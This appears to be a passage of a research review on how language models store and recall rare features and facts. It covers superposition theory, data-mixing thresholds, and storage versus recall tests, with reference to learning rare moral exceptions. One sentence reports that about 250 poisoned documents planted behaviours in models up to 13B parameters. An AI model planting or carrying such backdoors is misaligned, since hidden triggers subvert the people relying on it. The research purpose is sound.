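The loss is a poor measure of how many features a network represents weakly. At width 1,000 in the example, these features make up 95 per cent of all features but only about 18 per cent of activations, so the loss could fall steadily while the network still confused many of them.

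### Steep frequency distributions

The $1/m$ rule fails when frequencies fall very steeply. Across their small networks with strong superposition, Liu and colleagues found that

$$\alpha_m \approx \max\{1,\; 2(\alpha-1)\}.$$

The second term comes from the weakly represented features. If the network reads these badly at every width, their contribution to the loss is proportional to the total frequency of all features beyond rank $m^2/2$, which falls as $m^{-2(\alpha-1)}$. This loss therefore falls faster than $1/m$ once $\alpha$ exceeds 1.5, and at $\alpha = 2$ doubling the width cuts it to a quarter.

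This explanation is incomplete. If the loss were the sum of a strong part and a weak part, the part that falls more slowly would make up most of the loss at large widths, and the overall exponent would be the smaller of the two parts' exponents. Liu and colleagues suggest that when frequencies are steep, the trained model recovers the most frequent features so accurately that weakly represented ones cause most of the remaining loss. They present the formula as an observation and say they cannot predict where the change occurs. In further runs, where every feature could be strongly represented, the exponent for steep distributions was somewhat below $2(\alpha-1)$.

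When the distribution of feature frequencies is steep, the loss can fall quickly because the features that the network represents badly are too rare to add much to it. A rapid fall in loss is therefore not evidence that the network represents rare features well.

### Why an earlier count was linear in width

The figure of $m^2/2$ seems to conflict with the work of Elhage and colleagues, who found a limit that grows only in proportion to width. Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, restates it. The limit comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering data that are mostly zero from a small number of measurements. If each of $n$ features is active with probability $p$, the width must be at least of the order of

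$$m \sim n\,p\,\ln(1/p).$$

Ignoring a constant factor, this allows about 22 features per dimension if each feature is active in one input in a hundred, and about 145 if each is active in one in a thousand. At any fixed frequency, doubling the width doubles the number of features.

The two results make different assumptions about the data. If each of $n$ features is active with the same fixed probability $p$, an input contains $pn$ active features on average, so a larger $n$ means more interference on every input. Liu and colleagues instead hold the average number of active features at one, so a larger $n$ makes the features rarer. Their assumption seems more realistic for language, because a paragraph can cover only a limited number of concepts, however many the language has.

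Both results are also consistent with the capacity budget of Scherlis and colleagues. If each feature takes about half a dimension, as in the antipodal pairs of Elhage and colleagues, the number of features can only grow linearly with width. The 500,000 strongly represented features at width 1,000 would have a capacity of about 0.002 each, which adds up to the full budget of 1,000. So little capacity per feature is enough to represent it only when few other features are active at the same time.

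### Whether language models are in the strong regime

Liu and colleagues tested their account on four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They treated each token, a word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary, as a feature. They examined the output head, the final matrix in the model. It holds one vector per token and turns the last activation vector into a score for each possible next token.

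In the language models that Liu and colleagues studied, every token had a vector of non-zero length, although the vocabularies were much larger than the widths. Token frequencies followed a power law with exponent $\alpha$ close to 1, and the mean squared overlap between token vectors fell roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the width. Excluding the part of the loss that does not depend on model size, loss fell as a power of width with a fitted exponent of $0.91 \pm 0.04$. Liu and colleagues also inferred an exponent of $0.88 \pm 0.06$ for DeepMind's Chinchilla models from published results. Both exponents are close to the predicted value of 1, and Liu and colleagues conclude that language models are in the strong superposition regime.

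Shi and colleagues object that this evidence concerns only the output head and depends on treating tokens as features. Nobody measured the intermediate layers in this analysis. The objection is particularly relevant to values, because "this person has not consented" is not a token in the vocabulary, and a model that represents it presumably does so in its intermediate layers. Shi and colleagues think the matching exponents are a reason to test whether interference predicts how the loss changes, but don't establish the mechanism.

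The vocabularies are also too small to show what happens to features beyond $m^2/2$, where the toy model predicts confusion. A network needs a width of only about 510 to represent 130,000 tokens strongly, and all but the smallest language models are wider than that. Intermediate layers may have far more features. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) cites work that found about twelve million interpretable features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers who found them thought they had probably missed most of the model's features. For a billion features, the $m^2/2$ rule would require a width of about 45,000.

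The geometric evidence is also weaker than it looks, because random vectors have a mean squared overlap of $1/m$ too. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) compared the vectors that dozens of open models assign to input tokens. In many models, these vectors stayed close to the nearly perpendicular arrangement they had at random initialization. The $1/m$ pattern could therefore be partly left over from initialization.

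Guha also found a group of models, mostly narrower ones, whose token vectors were far from perpendicular, with average cosine similarities typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Nearly all of them use the same matrix for input and output. Guha concludes that these models do not use superposition at this level, which would be an exception to Liu and colleagues' claim. But high similarity in an output head can be harmless, because adding the same vector to every token's vector increases the overlaps but changes all the scores equally, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

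Guha's larger models tended to have smaller overlaps than their width required, which seemed to leave less room for additional directions. Guha does not settle whether the cause is a trade-off between stability and capacity, a limit on how many concepts are useful, or some other difference between large and small models. If the same holds for features in intermediate layers, extra width may clarify existing features more than it adds new ones.

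The fitted exponents don't isolate the effect of width either, because larger models in these families also have more layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss must come from processing in the layers, and argue that this part probably falls at a similar rate. They note that models above about 70 billion parameters seem to have grown mainly by adding layers. A larger model therefore gains any benefit that width has for rare features only if it is also wider.

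### Storing a feature and reading it

Representing a feature can mean several things, which require very different widths. Storing it requires the least. If only a few features are active at a time, the number a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, because high-dimensional spaces contain exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. By this measure, even the narrowest language models have room for any plausible list of moral considerations.

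Stored information also has to be accessible. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show that reading features by projecting onto one fixed direction for each, which they call linear accessibility, needs more width than storing them. If each of $n$ features must be read to within $\epsilon$ on every input with at most $k$ active features, a width of the order of $k^2\log n$ is enough, and no arrangement can do much better. A width of about $k\log(n/k)$ is enough if the features are recovered with a more elaborate, nonlinear procedure.

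The width bound is quadratic in $k$ because interference adds up. If $k$ features are active and each disturbs a reading in the same direction, the total stays below $\epsilon$ only when each overlap is below $\epsilon/k$. Typical overlaps are about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so the width $m$ must grow as $k^2/\epsilon^2$. The total number of features matters much less because it enters only through a logarithm. A feature is harder to read when more others are active at the same time, but its own rarity doesn't appear in the bound.

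Garg and colleagues also show that features with strongly overlapping directions can sometimes be easy to read. In their example, the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but the network reads each feature along a separate direction, perpendicular to the other feature's. The overlaps that Liu and colleagues measured are therefore not enough to determine how well a language model can read its features. They are enough in the toy model, because it uses the same vectors to write and read features.

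The $k^2$ requirement covers the worst possible input. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, shows that a typical input needs much less. If feature directions are random, the disturbances from different features partly cancel, and a width of

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2n}{\delta}\right)$$

keeps all readings within $\epsilon$, with a probability of failure of at most $\delta$ and no other noise. For ten million features, ten of them active, an error of at most 0.5 and a one per cent chance of failure, this gives a width of about 1,700. Applying the same bound to every pair of features, so as to cover every combination of ten, gives about 29,000. With twenty active features, the typical case needs twice as much width and the worst case four times as much.

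Most language models are wide enough for the typical case in this example, but few if any are wide enough for the worst. A value exception may be closer to the worst case than one would expect from its frequency. Vompa's guarantee assumes that the strengths of the active features are independent of the directions, but a trained network can adapt its directions to common combinations of features. "Christmas" and "December" may point in similar directions, which helps the network read both when they occur together. The network doesn't get this help with "Christmas in July". A familiar consideration could likewise be harder to read in an unfamiliar combination than in its usual setting.

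### Computing with a feature

A network often has to combine a feature with others to use it. In the pharmacy case, the danger to the child justifies taking the medicine only if the medicine would save the child and the owner is out of reach. This is a logical AND, the operation that Adler and Shavit study. They consider a network that receives a few active features in superposition and must output $N$ new features, also in superposition, each the AND of two inputs.

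Their lower bound comes from counting. The same $N$ outputs can stand in $N!$ different orders, so a network that can implement any such list must have enough settings to distinguish them, which takes about $N\log N$ bits. A layer of width $m$ has about $m^2$ weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the number of layers is also fixed, then

$$m \gtrsim \sqrt{N\log N},$$

and the network can compute at most about $m^2/\log m$ features. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to this limit. Doubling the width nearly quadruples the number of features that a network can compute, while the number it can store is roughly squared.

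Shi and colleagues point out that the bound applies to a network that must be able to implement any list of the given kind. A network built for one particular list may need much less width, so the bound does not rule out any single exception. It limits how many unrelated exceptions a network can hold, and exceptions that follow from a shared principle would take up less room. Some other results in this area are too abstract for us to learn much about real models from them. One construction that Shi and colleagues describe needs a width that grows as $\log^8 n$, which is about 25 billion for a million features.

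The bound also links a network's ability to compute to its number of parameters. Katta argues that this number limits performance more than width does, because language models with the same number of parameters perform about equally well across a wide range of shapes. A model with twice the width and a quarter of the layers has the same number of parameters but half as many neurons. If both models learned the same features, the wider one would have to represent twice as many features per neuron, even though the features are no rarer in its data. Katta concludes that either superposition is an incomplete theory or the two models learn different features. If parameters matter more than width, added layers may help a model compute with a rare consideration even when no single layer has more room to store it.

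Training may also fall well short of what is possible. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. Trained on squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest, even though all were sparse. An earlier experiment had seemed to show a network computing more functions than it had neurons, but Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced its advantage to a side effect of the set-up.

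When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used a loss function that raised errors to a power higher than two, the network spread its errors almost evenly over all 100 features. With the fourth power, each feature used five to seven neurons and shared them with others, although the outputs were about a fifth too small. A higher power penalizes one large error more than many small ones, which removes the advantage of abandoning some features completely. In this case, changing the loss function recovered the dropped computations without extra width.

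### What a value consideration needs

A stored consideration cannot affect a choice unless a later layer can read it. If its influence is the same in every context, reading it may be enough, because the network can add it to the other considerations with a fixed weight. A large enough weight would even override a rule. But considerations that reverse a verdict usually do so only under certain conditions. For such a value exception, the network must store the consideration, read it, compute whether the conditions hold, and use the result in the decision.

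Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to read a property from a network's activation vectors, but a successful probe does not show that the network uses that property. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that even suitable random one-layer networks make the AND of every pair of inputs readable, although they were never trained to use it. A probe could therefore find "the child will die and the owner is out of reach" in a network that never acts on it.

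## Training experiments on rare material and model size

The theory in the previous section predicts that wider networks recover rarer features, but not how rare a piece of knowledge has to be before a language model fails to learn it. Researchers can measure this by mixing a known amount of rare material into ordinary text, training models of different sizes on the mixture, and testing which of them learned it. Gu, Lyu and colleagues did this with invented biographies in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025). When a model was below a certain size, or the biographies made up less than a certain share of the training data, the model learned almost none of them, even though they would have filled only about a tenth of its estimated capacity.

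### Biographies mixed into web text

Each biography gives one invented person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Gu and colleagues drew every value at random, so knowing where someone was born doesn't help a model guess where she works. They used templates to turn the values into sentences, and changed the wording and order every time a biography came up in training. To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and counted its answer as correct only if it exactly matched the biography. Guessing is right about 0.4 per cent of the time.

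The mixing ratio is the fraction of the training text made up of biographies. The rest came from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web text. Gu and colleagues used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

At a fixed ratio, accuracy stayed near zero as model size increased up to a critical size, then rose quickly to more than 60 per cent. The critical size was larger when the ratio was lower. Raising the ratio had a similar effect. Models with 70 million parameters, trained on a mixture with 320,000 biographies, did no better than guessing at ratios up to 0.2. Their accuracy was 0.8 per cent at a ratio of 0.25, 7 per cent at 0.3, 40 per cent at 0.4 and 58 per cent at 0.45. Models with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies stayed near zero up to a ratio of 0.3 and reached about 80 per cent at 0.4.

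More training hardly helped below the threshold. At a ratio of 0.2, Gu and colleagues trained a 70M model for 16 times as long, showing it each biography about 3,000 times, and its accuracy was still near zero. A 410M model did no better after about 200 exposures per biography. The 70M models took much longer to reach 40 per cent accuracy as the ratio fell. At a ratio of 0.25, they took more than twice as long as predicted by an exponential curve fitted to the higher ratios.

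Gu and colleagues saw the same transitions in the loss, which changes continuously. This matters because exact-match scoring gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, which can make gradual learning look sudden. The evidence for larger models is more limited. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters also had a threshold in the mixing ratio, but the cost of training limited these runs to 20,000 and 10,000 biographies and to one or two billion tokens of text.

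### Procedures have thresholds too

A value exception is more like a rule for deciding cases than a birth date, so it matters whether the same thing happens when models learn procedures. Gu and colleagues tested this by training models to calculate the slope of a line through two points. They took OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, replaced every page containing the word "slope" with worked examples, and mixed the result with FineWeb-Edu. Accuracy on new slope problems again stayed low until the model size or the mixing ratio passed a threshold.

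The models that succeeded had learned the procedure. A typical run at a ratio of 0.4 contained fewer than 3.5 million of the 99 million possible problems, yet the model solved 60 per cent of problems drawn from the full range. On a second task, finding the largest of 30 numbers, a 70M model reached 60 per cent accuracy after seeing fewer than 3,500 different examples out of about $10^{60}$ possible inputs. This task had the same kind of threshold in both model size and ratio.

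A model can therefore fail to learn a general rule in the same way it can fail to learn an isolated fact. But when a model does learn a rule, a few thousand examples may be enough to cover an enormous number of cases. Both tasks are simple calculations that don't require a model to let one consideration override another.

### Why training skips material that would fit

Lack of capacity doesn't explain these failures. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found that models trained only on invented biographies could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. By that estimate, a 70M model can hold 140 million bits. Leaving aside the name, each biography contains about 46 bits (one of 33,600 birth dates, one of 200 cities and so on), so 320,000 biographies need about 15 million bits. The 410M model's 1.28 million biographies need about 7 per cent of its capacity.

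Gu and colleagues explain the result by treating a well-trained model as an ideal learner that uses a fixed number of bits to minimize its average loss. They compare this to packing a knapsack with a weight limit. If the items can be divided, the best method is to add them in order of value per kilogram, starting with the highest, until the knapsack is full.

If a fact comes up in one prediction in a million, storing one bit about it lowers the average loss by a millionth of a bit, because it saves one bit of loss each time the fact comes up. In general, the gain per stored bit equals the fact's frequency $f$ until the model has stored the whole fact.

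Web text gives diminishing returns, because the most useful patterns come first and each further bit helps less. The loss on such text usually falls as a power of model size $M$,

$$L(M) = C + A\,M^{-\alpha},$$

so one more bit of capacity lowers it by about $\alpha A\,M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. If the rare material is a small part of the data, storing a fact is worthwhile only when

$$f > \alpha A\,M^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

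The right-hand side is the threshold frequency. Here $\alpha$ describes how fast the loss on web text falls with model size. It is unrelated to the $\alpha$ of the previous section, which described how steeply feature frequencies fall.

For example, suppose that storing another bit about web text would lower the loss by three millionths of a bit. That is more than the model would gain by using the same capacity for the fact that comes up once in a million predictions. With the value of $\alpha$ that Gu and colleagues measured, a model ten times as large gains about 19 times less from its next bit about web text, so it would lower the loss more by storing the fact.

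This also explains why the change is so sharp. All the biographies have the same frequency, so they all become worth storing at the same model size. The gain per bit stays the same as the model stores more of them, so all additional capacity goes to biographies until the model has stored every one. In natural data, where frequencies and difficulty vary, different items would become worth storing at different model sizes, and Gu and colleagues expect the change to look more gradual.

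The reasoning resembles the capacity budget of Scherlis and colleagues, in which dimensions go to the features with the largest marginal benefit. Their budget is the width of one layer, whereas the budget here is the information in all of a model's weights. A threshold in these experiments is therefore evidence of competition for capacity, but not evidence that superposition causes it.

### How the threshold falls with model size

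Gu and colleagues tested the predicted law with 10,000 biographies, which they divided into 100 groups whose frequencies followed a power law. The biographies made up 1 per cent of the training data. For each model, they went from the most common group to the rarest and took the threshold to be the frequency of the first group on which accuracy was below 80 per cent.

The threshold fell in proportion to model size raised to the power $-1.152$. The loss on web text gave $\alpha \approx 0.283$, so the predicted exponent was $-1.283$, which is fairly close. With the measured exponent, doubling a model's size lowers the threshold by a factor of 2.2, and making the model ten times as large lowers it by a factor of about 14.

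A rough check against the main experiments gives the fitted law less support. At the ratios where recall began, one biography made up about 0.8 to 0.9 millionths of the training text for the 70M models and 0.23 to 0.31 millionths for the 410M models. This is about a threefold fall, whereas the law predicts a nearly eightfold one. Each biography appeared about a quarter as often in the 410M models' training, which may explain part of the difference, but the exponent is clearly too imprecise to extrapolate from confidently.

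The law also concerns an item's share of the training text, and developers usually give larger models more text. If the model and dataset both grow tenfold, the share an item needs falls by a factor of 14, but the number of appearances it needs falls by only about 30 per cent. A moral case that only a few hundred documents discuss therefore gains little from this kind of scaling unless the added text discusses it too. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports a similar pattern for planted behaviours. About 250 documents compromised models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest.

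Gu and colleagues also looked for the law in existing open models, using PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on facts from Wikidata. Because nobody knows exactly how often each fact appears in these models' training data, they used monthly views of the relevant Wikipedia page as a substitute. They defined a model's threshold as the lowest popularity above which it answered 60 per cent of questions correctly. In the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, larger models generally had lower thresholds. The relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, but its slope differed between families.

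A single line also fitted 30 models from several families reasonably well. Gu and colleagues used that line to estimate that GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has not published, has 514 billion parameters, with a 95 per cent interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. The trend is real, but a model's size only loosely predicts which facts it has learned.

### A million exceptions in a trillion parameters

The simplest reply to the worry about lost values is that large models have far more capacity than a list of exceptions would require. A million value exceptions at 200 bits each, roughly a sentence or two of well-compressed English, would take 200 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, they would fill 100 million parameters, or 0.01 per cent of a trillion-parameter model.

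Estimates of how much a model can store vary, but the exact figure hardly matters. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, stored about 1.3 times less than ordinary models of the same total size. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter for models trained on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so any improvement had to come from memorization.

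*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives earlier estimates of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured 0.78 bits in small models that memorized random labels. At capacities from 0.78 to 4 bits per parameter, the million exceptions would take up between 0.026 and 0.005 per cent of the trillion-parameter model.

But a trained model has no empty space for them. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store 3.6 gigabytes, about 2,000 times less than the raw text. Much of the text is redundant, but it still contains far more to learn than the model can hold. On Gu and colleagues' account, each exception must therefore compete for space with the least useful thing the model would otherwise learn about ordinary text. If the exceptions fall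 below the threshold frequency, the model stores none of them, however little space they need, as in the small example of the 70M model and its biographies.

The threshold for a model with a trillion parameters is uncertain. Extrapolating from the 410M result, the fitted law puts it at about one part in 30 billion of the training data. In a training set of 15 trillion tokens, that is around 500 tokens, or five passages as long as one of the invented biographies. If the threshold instead keeps falling at the slower rate seen between the 70M and 410M models, it would be about 300 such passages. Both estimates extrapolate over a more than 2,000-fold increase in model size. The five-passage estimate is also doubtful because the theory assumes sufficient training, and Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only half as much as usual after 100 exposures.

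The storage calculation therefore rules out the possibility that the exceptions are too numerous to fit. But a model might still fail to learn an exception that appears only a handful of times. A famous dilemma such as the locked pharmacy probably appears far more often than needed, even by the higher estimate.

### Forgetting between examples

Gu and colleagues describe the best final state for a model of limited capacity. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) study how training gets there, and their explanation of the same pattern relies more on forgetting.

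The experiments began with a mixture of 32 simple regression tasks and a linear network. The best network of width $N$ keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility, defined as the frequency of a task multiplied by how much the feature contributes to it. Because a linear network gains nothing from superposition, a rare feature is always at a disadvantage in this model, whereas rarity could cancel out in the toy models with a ReLU.

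Huang and colleagues then withheld the rarest task for long periods and reintroduced it in larger batches, keeping its overall frequency the same. A narrow network briefly represented the task after each batch, but updates from the common tasks erased that representation before the next one. A wide network had already learned the common tasks well, so they produced only weak updates. The network therefore kept part of what it had learned about the rare task and added to it with the next batch.

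To test this in language models, they trained models from the open OLMo family, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They added two invented tasks to ordinary training text, one comparing tokens by a hidden order and one based on modular addition. The most frequent version had about 1,000 examples per batch, and the rarest had one example every ten batches. They kept half of the 10,000 possible examples of each task for testing, so a model could do well only by learning the rule. The larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than the smaller ones did.

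The models also had a higher loss on the task when the same total number of examples came in clusters up to 100 batches apart. Huang and colleagues measured how much updates from ordinary text overlapped with the update that the comparison task required. The overlap averaged almost zero in a model with a billion parameters and about 0.10 in one with 20 million, where it varied widely from batch to batch. The earlier paper *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) suggested that models do not retain some rare facts because those facts appear only early in training and later material overwrites them.

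The two explanations are compatible. Huang and colleagues' linear model also has a threshold set by competition with common material, and they present their account as explaining part of the effect of scale. If updates from common material erase rare exceptions, developers should also be able to reduce the loss by spreading the exceptions evenly through training, without adding more of them. Huang and colleagues also stress that a small model can often learn a task in later training after failing to learn it from the original mixture, so in these cases the obstacle is the data mixture rather than the model's capacity.

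### Natural text and exceptions to a rule

Controlled experiments use unusually uniform material, so training on natural text is a useful comparison. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) followed four OLMo-2 models through training on tasks that require comparing two entities. The 1B and 7B models never learned to compare them correctly and kept relying on a shortcut based on position. The 13B model switched to the correct method after about a trillion tokens, and the 32B model after about 400 billion. This is the pattern we would expect from a threshold, and it appeared in models much larger than those in the controlled runs. It also resembles the feared failure with values, because the smaller models kept a simple rule that the larger ones abandoned.

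*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that a 1B OLMo model was very likely to represent a factual relation linearly once the average number of times the relation's subjects and objects appeared together passed a threshold. This held even early in training.

For individual facts, the threshold looks much less sharp. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts a 1B model learned during training. The model learned some facts that appeared only one to ten times and forgot some that appeared more than a thousand times. Frequency affects the odds of learning a natural fact, but it isn't the only factor. One likely reason is that natural facts are often connected to other things a model has learned.

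*Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (2020) reports the experiment that most closely resembles learning a value exception. BERT, an early language model, was trained on regular facts, which followed a pattern, and a smaller number of exceptions. When every fact appeared once, the model learned all the regular facts and about 80 per cent of the exceptions. When each exception appeared ten times, it learned all the exceptions, but its accuracy on the regular facts fell to about 90 per cent.

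The exceptions were thus harder to learn even when each appeared as often as each regular fact, because the regular facts followed a pattern. Repeating the exceptions removed this disadvantage but made the model worse at applying the rule. BERT is very small by current standards, and a larger model might have learned both without difficulty, but the result shows that training heavily on exceptions can make a model worse at ordinary cases.

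### Raising the frequency of rare cases

If frequency determines what a model learns, developers can help it learn rare material by making that material more frequent. The obvious method is to increase the material's share of the training data, called the mixing ratio, but this can damage the model's other abilities. When Gu and colleagues raised the ratio to 0.3 for a 410M model, its average score on five general tests fell by about two percentage points, and it still learned almost none of the 1.28 million biographies. They also tried two methods that leave the ratio unchanged.

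One method is to discard some of the rare material at random and repeat the rest more often. At a ratio of 0.2, a model trained on all 1.28 million biographies did no better than guessing. Keeping a quarter of them raised accuracy to 24 per cent, and keeping 56 per cent raised it to 40 per cent. These figures appear to include the discarded biographies. If so, the model trained on a quarter of the biographies had learned nearly everything in that quarter. Keeping 62.5 per cent made each biography too rare again, and accuracy fell to about 1 per cent. The method also worked on short biographies of about 275,000 real people from Wikipedia, where discarding half of them quadrupled the number of facts learned.

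The other method is to add compact restatements. For the Wikipedia biographies, Gu and colleagues wrote each person's name, birth date and occupation as a short line of labelled items and mixed these lines with the full paragraphs. Because the lines use few tokens, each fact appears more often within the same amount of text. When the lines amounted to 10 per cent of the original biographies' length, facts appeared about twice as often and the model learned four times as many. At 30 per cent, they appeared about three times as often and it learned 20 times as many. The test questions were ordinary sentences, so the model could use what it had learned from the compact lines in a different form.

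For value exceptions, discarding is less attractive than compact restatement because it saves some exceptions by giving up others, which restatement doesn't require. Discarding would make sense only if the exceptions that were kept taught a principle that covered the discarded ones. To use compact restatement, a developer could state exceptions as brief explicit rules and repeat them alongside longer discussions. Even 300 passages of 100 tokens for each of a million exceptions would total 30 billion tokens, or 0.2 per cent of a 15-trillion-token training set. Giving errors on these passages extra weight in the loss should work much like repeating them, by the reasoning behind the threshold.

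Marking the source of valuable text may help too. In one experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, useful text made up one eighth of the training tokens and each useful fact appeared 100 times. The junk text reduced the model's stored useful knowledge by a factor of 20. Adding a special token to the start of every useful passage cut that factor to two, although the model received no explanation of the token. Repetition also helped in their set-up. With 1,000 exposures and no special token, the factor was only 1.3. But the 70M model learned nothing from 3,000 exposures, so the effect of repetition probably depends on how much a model can still learn from the rest of the data.

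Huang and colleagues likewise suggest that making a task more frequent may teach it more efficiently than enlarging the model. All these methods require someone to identify the rare cases first. The tests measured only recall of facts, so they don't show that a model that can state an exception would also act on it.

### Facts that cannot be inferred

The main limit of the biography experiments is that their facts are arbitrary. Nobody could work out one invented person's birth city from another's, so a model has to store each one separately. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) distinguishes such atomic facts from transferable rules, which apply to many cases. If an exception follows from rules a model has learned for other reasons, the model may get the exception right without having seen it, as the successful models did with new slope problems.

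The relevant frequency would then be that of the underlying principle. If a principle underlies 1,000 exceptions that each appear ten times, it appears 10,000 times in all, and the model has to store it only once. The principle that saving a life can justify taking property is probably of this kind. The exact conditions under which local law lets a pharmacist supply a medicine without a prescription are more like a birth date, and a model that had never learned them could not reliably reconstruct them.

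## What finished models keep of rare material

In the previous section's experiments, researchers chose how often each item appeared in training. Outsiders can't do this for finished commercial models, and usually don't know what those models trained on. They can still test what a model reproduces, or remove some of its capacity and see what it loses.

### Errors on rare facts as missing knowledge

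Early studies generally took a model's wrong answers about rare facts as a sign that it had not learned them. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) found that models were more likely to answer a question correctly when more training documents mentioned the entities in both the question and its answer. Larger models did better on rare facts, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to compete on questions that few training documents supported. Mallen and colleagues, who built the PopQA questions mentioned in the previous section, reached a similar result in 2023. As *CoLoTa* (2025) summarizes it, models were worse at memorizing facts about less popular subjects.

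These errors may occur because a model lacks a rare fact or because it has stored the fact but cannot retrieve it. If the fact is missing, it is like a dropped feature, and only a larger model or more data can restore it.

### Testing storage and recall separately

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of failure. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. They tested 13 language models from the Gemini, GPT and Gemma families, collecting eight answers to every question.

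One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. To test whether a model had encoded this fact, Calderon and colleagues gave it the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and had it continue the text. They also gave it the same passage followed by a question asking for the name. Both tasks recreate the context in which the fact probably appeared in the training data.

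To test whether the model knew the fact, they removed the passage and asked four short questions. Two asked for the bassist, one in formal and one in conversational wording. The other two named Paterson and asked for the band. The grade for a question $q$ is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q},$$

where $c_q$ is the number of correct answers and $i_q$ the number of incorrect ones. A model encodes a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tasks. It knows the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four short questions.

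An encoded fact is stored, and a known fact is accessible in several different settings. Calderon and colleagues tested knowledge with and without thinking, the intermediate text a model generates before its answer. They tested encoding only without thinking, so that a model could not work out the missing name by reasoning.

### More recall failures than storage failures

The strongest models had encoded nearly everything. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 98 per cent of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95 per cent, although the later GPT-5.2 encoded only 92 per cent. Without thinking, however, Gemini-3-Pro failed to recall 25.8 per cent of all facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 33.7 per cent. (The paper's introduction gives this range as 25 to 33 per cent and its results section as 26 to 34. The detailed figures fit the second range.)

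Calderon and colleagues used page views to compare popular facts with rare ones. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5 per cent of facts from the least viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6 per cent of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3 per cent of the encoded rare ones. The other leading models showed the same pattern, and several had a recall gap of more than 25 percentage points.

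At these rates, Gemini-3-Pro has not encoded about 55 of every 1,000 rare facts, and has encoded but cannot directly recall about 347 more. Roughly six out of seven failures on rare facts are therefore failures of recall, which is very different from what Kandpal and colleagues described.

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that the models had encoded but could not directly recall, compared with at most a fifth of the facts they had not encoded. Thinking helped most where recall was worst. For Gemini-3-Pro, it raised recall of encoded facts by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. Even after thinking, about 157 of the 1,000 rare facts were encoded but could not be recalled.

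Thinking made the models trained to do it more consistent in giving correct answers. Calderon and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that, in these models, thinking only makes answers more varied, so that some happen to be right. The Gemma models, which had no such training and were prompted to reason step by step, did become less consistent. The models may also infer the answers from related facts rather than recall them. Calderon and colleagues think this is less likely for simple facts like these, but their results don't rule it out. For a value exception the difference would hardly matter, since a model that works out why the child's life overrides the property rule is as useful as one that remembers the exception.

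The direction of a question also affected recall. GPT-5 answered both questions in the original direction for 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded, and both reversed questions for 74 per cent. When the models could choose from four answers, reversed questions were no harder than the others, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The models had evidently stored the connection in a form that let them recognize the right answer even when they could not produce it.

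### Does size help with recall?

Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models store more facts but do not necessarily get better at recalling them. Their main evidence comes from four Gemma models. From the 1-billion-parameter model to the 27-billion-parameter one, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85 to 23 per cent, while the share encoded but not recalled, even with thinking, rose from 13 to about 32 per cent.

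This second share rises partly because a larger model has more encoded facts to fail to recall. The smallest Gemma model directly recalled about 6 per cent of the facts it had encoded, while the three larger ones recalled 24, 37 and 47 per cent. The larger models were therefore better at recall as well, even though their encoded facts presumably included harder ones. Calderon and colleagues are right that storage is no longer the main obstacle for the strongest models, but their data don't show that size has stopped helping with recall.

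### How strict the two tests are

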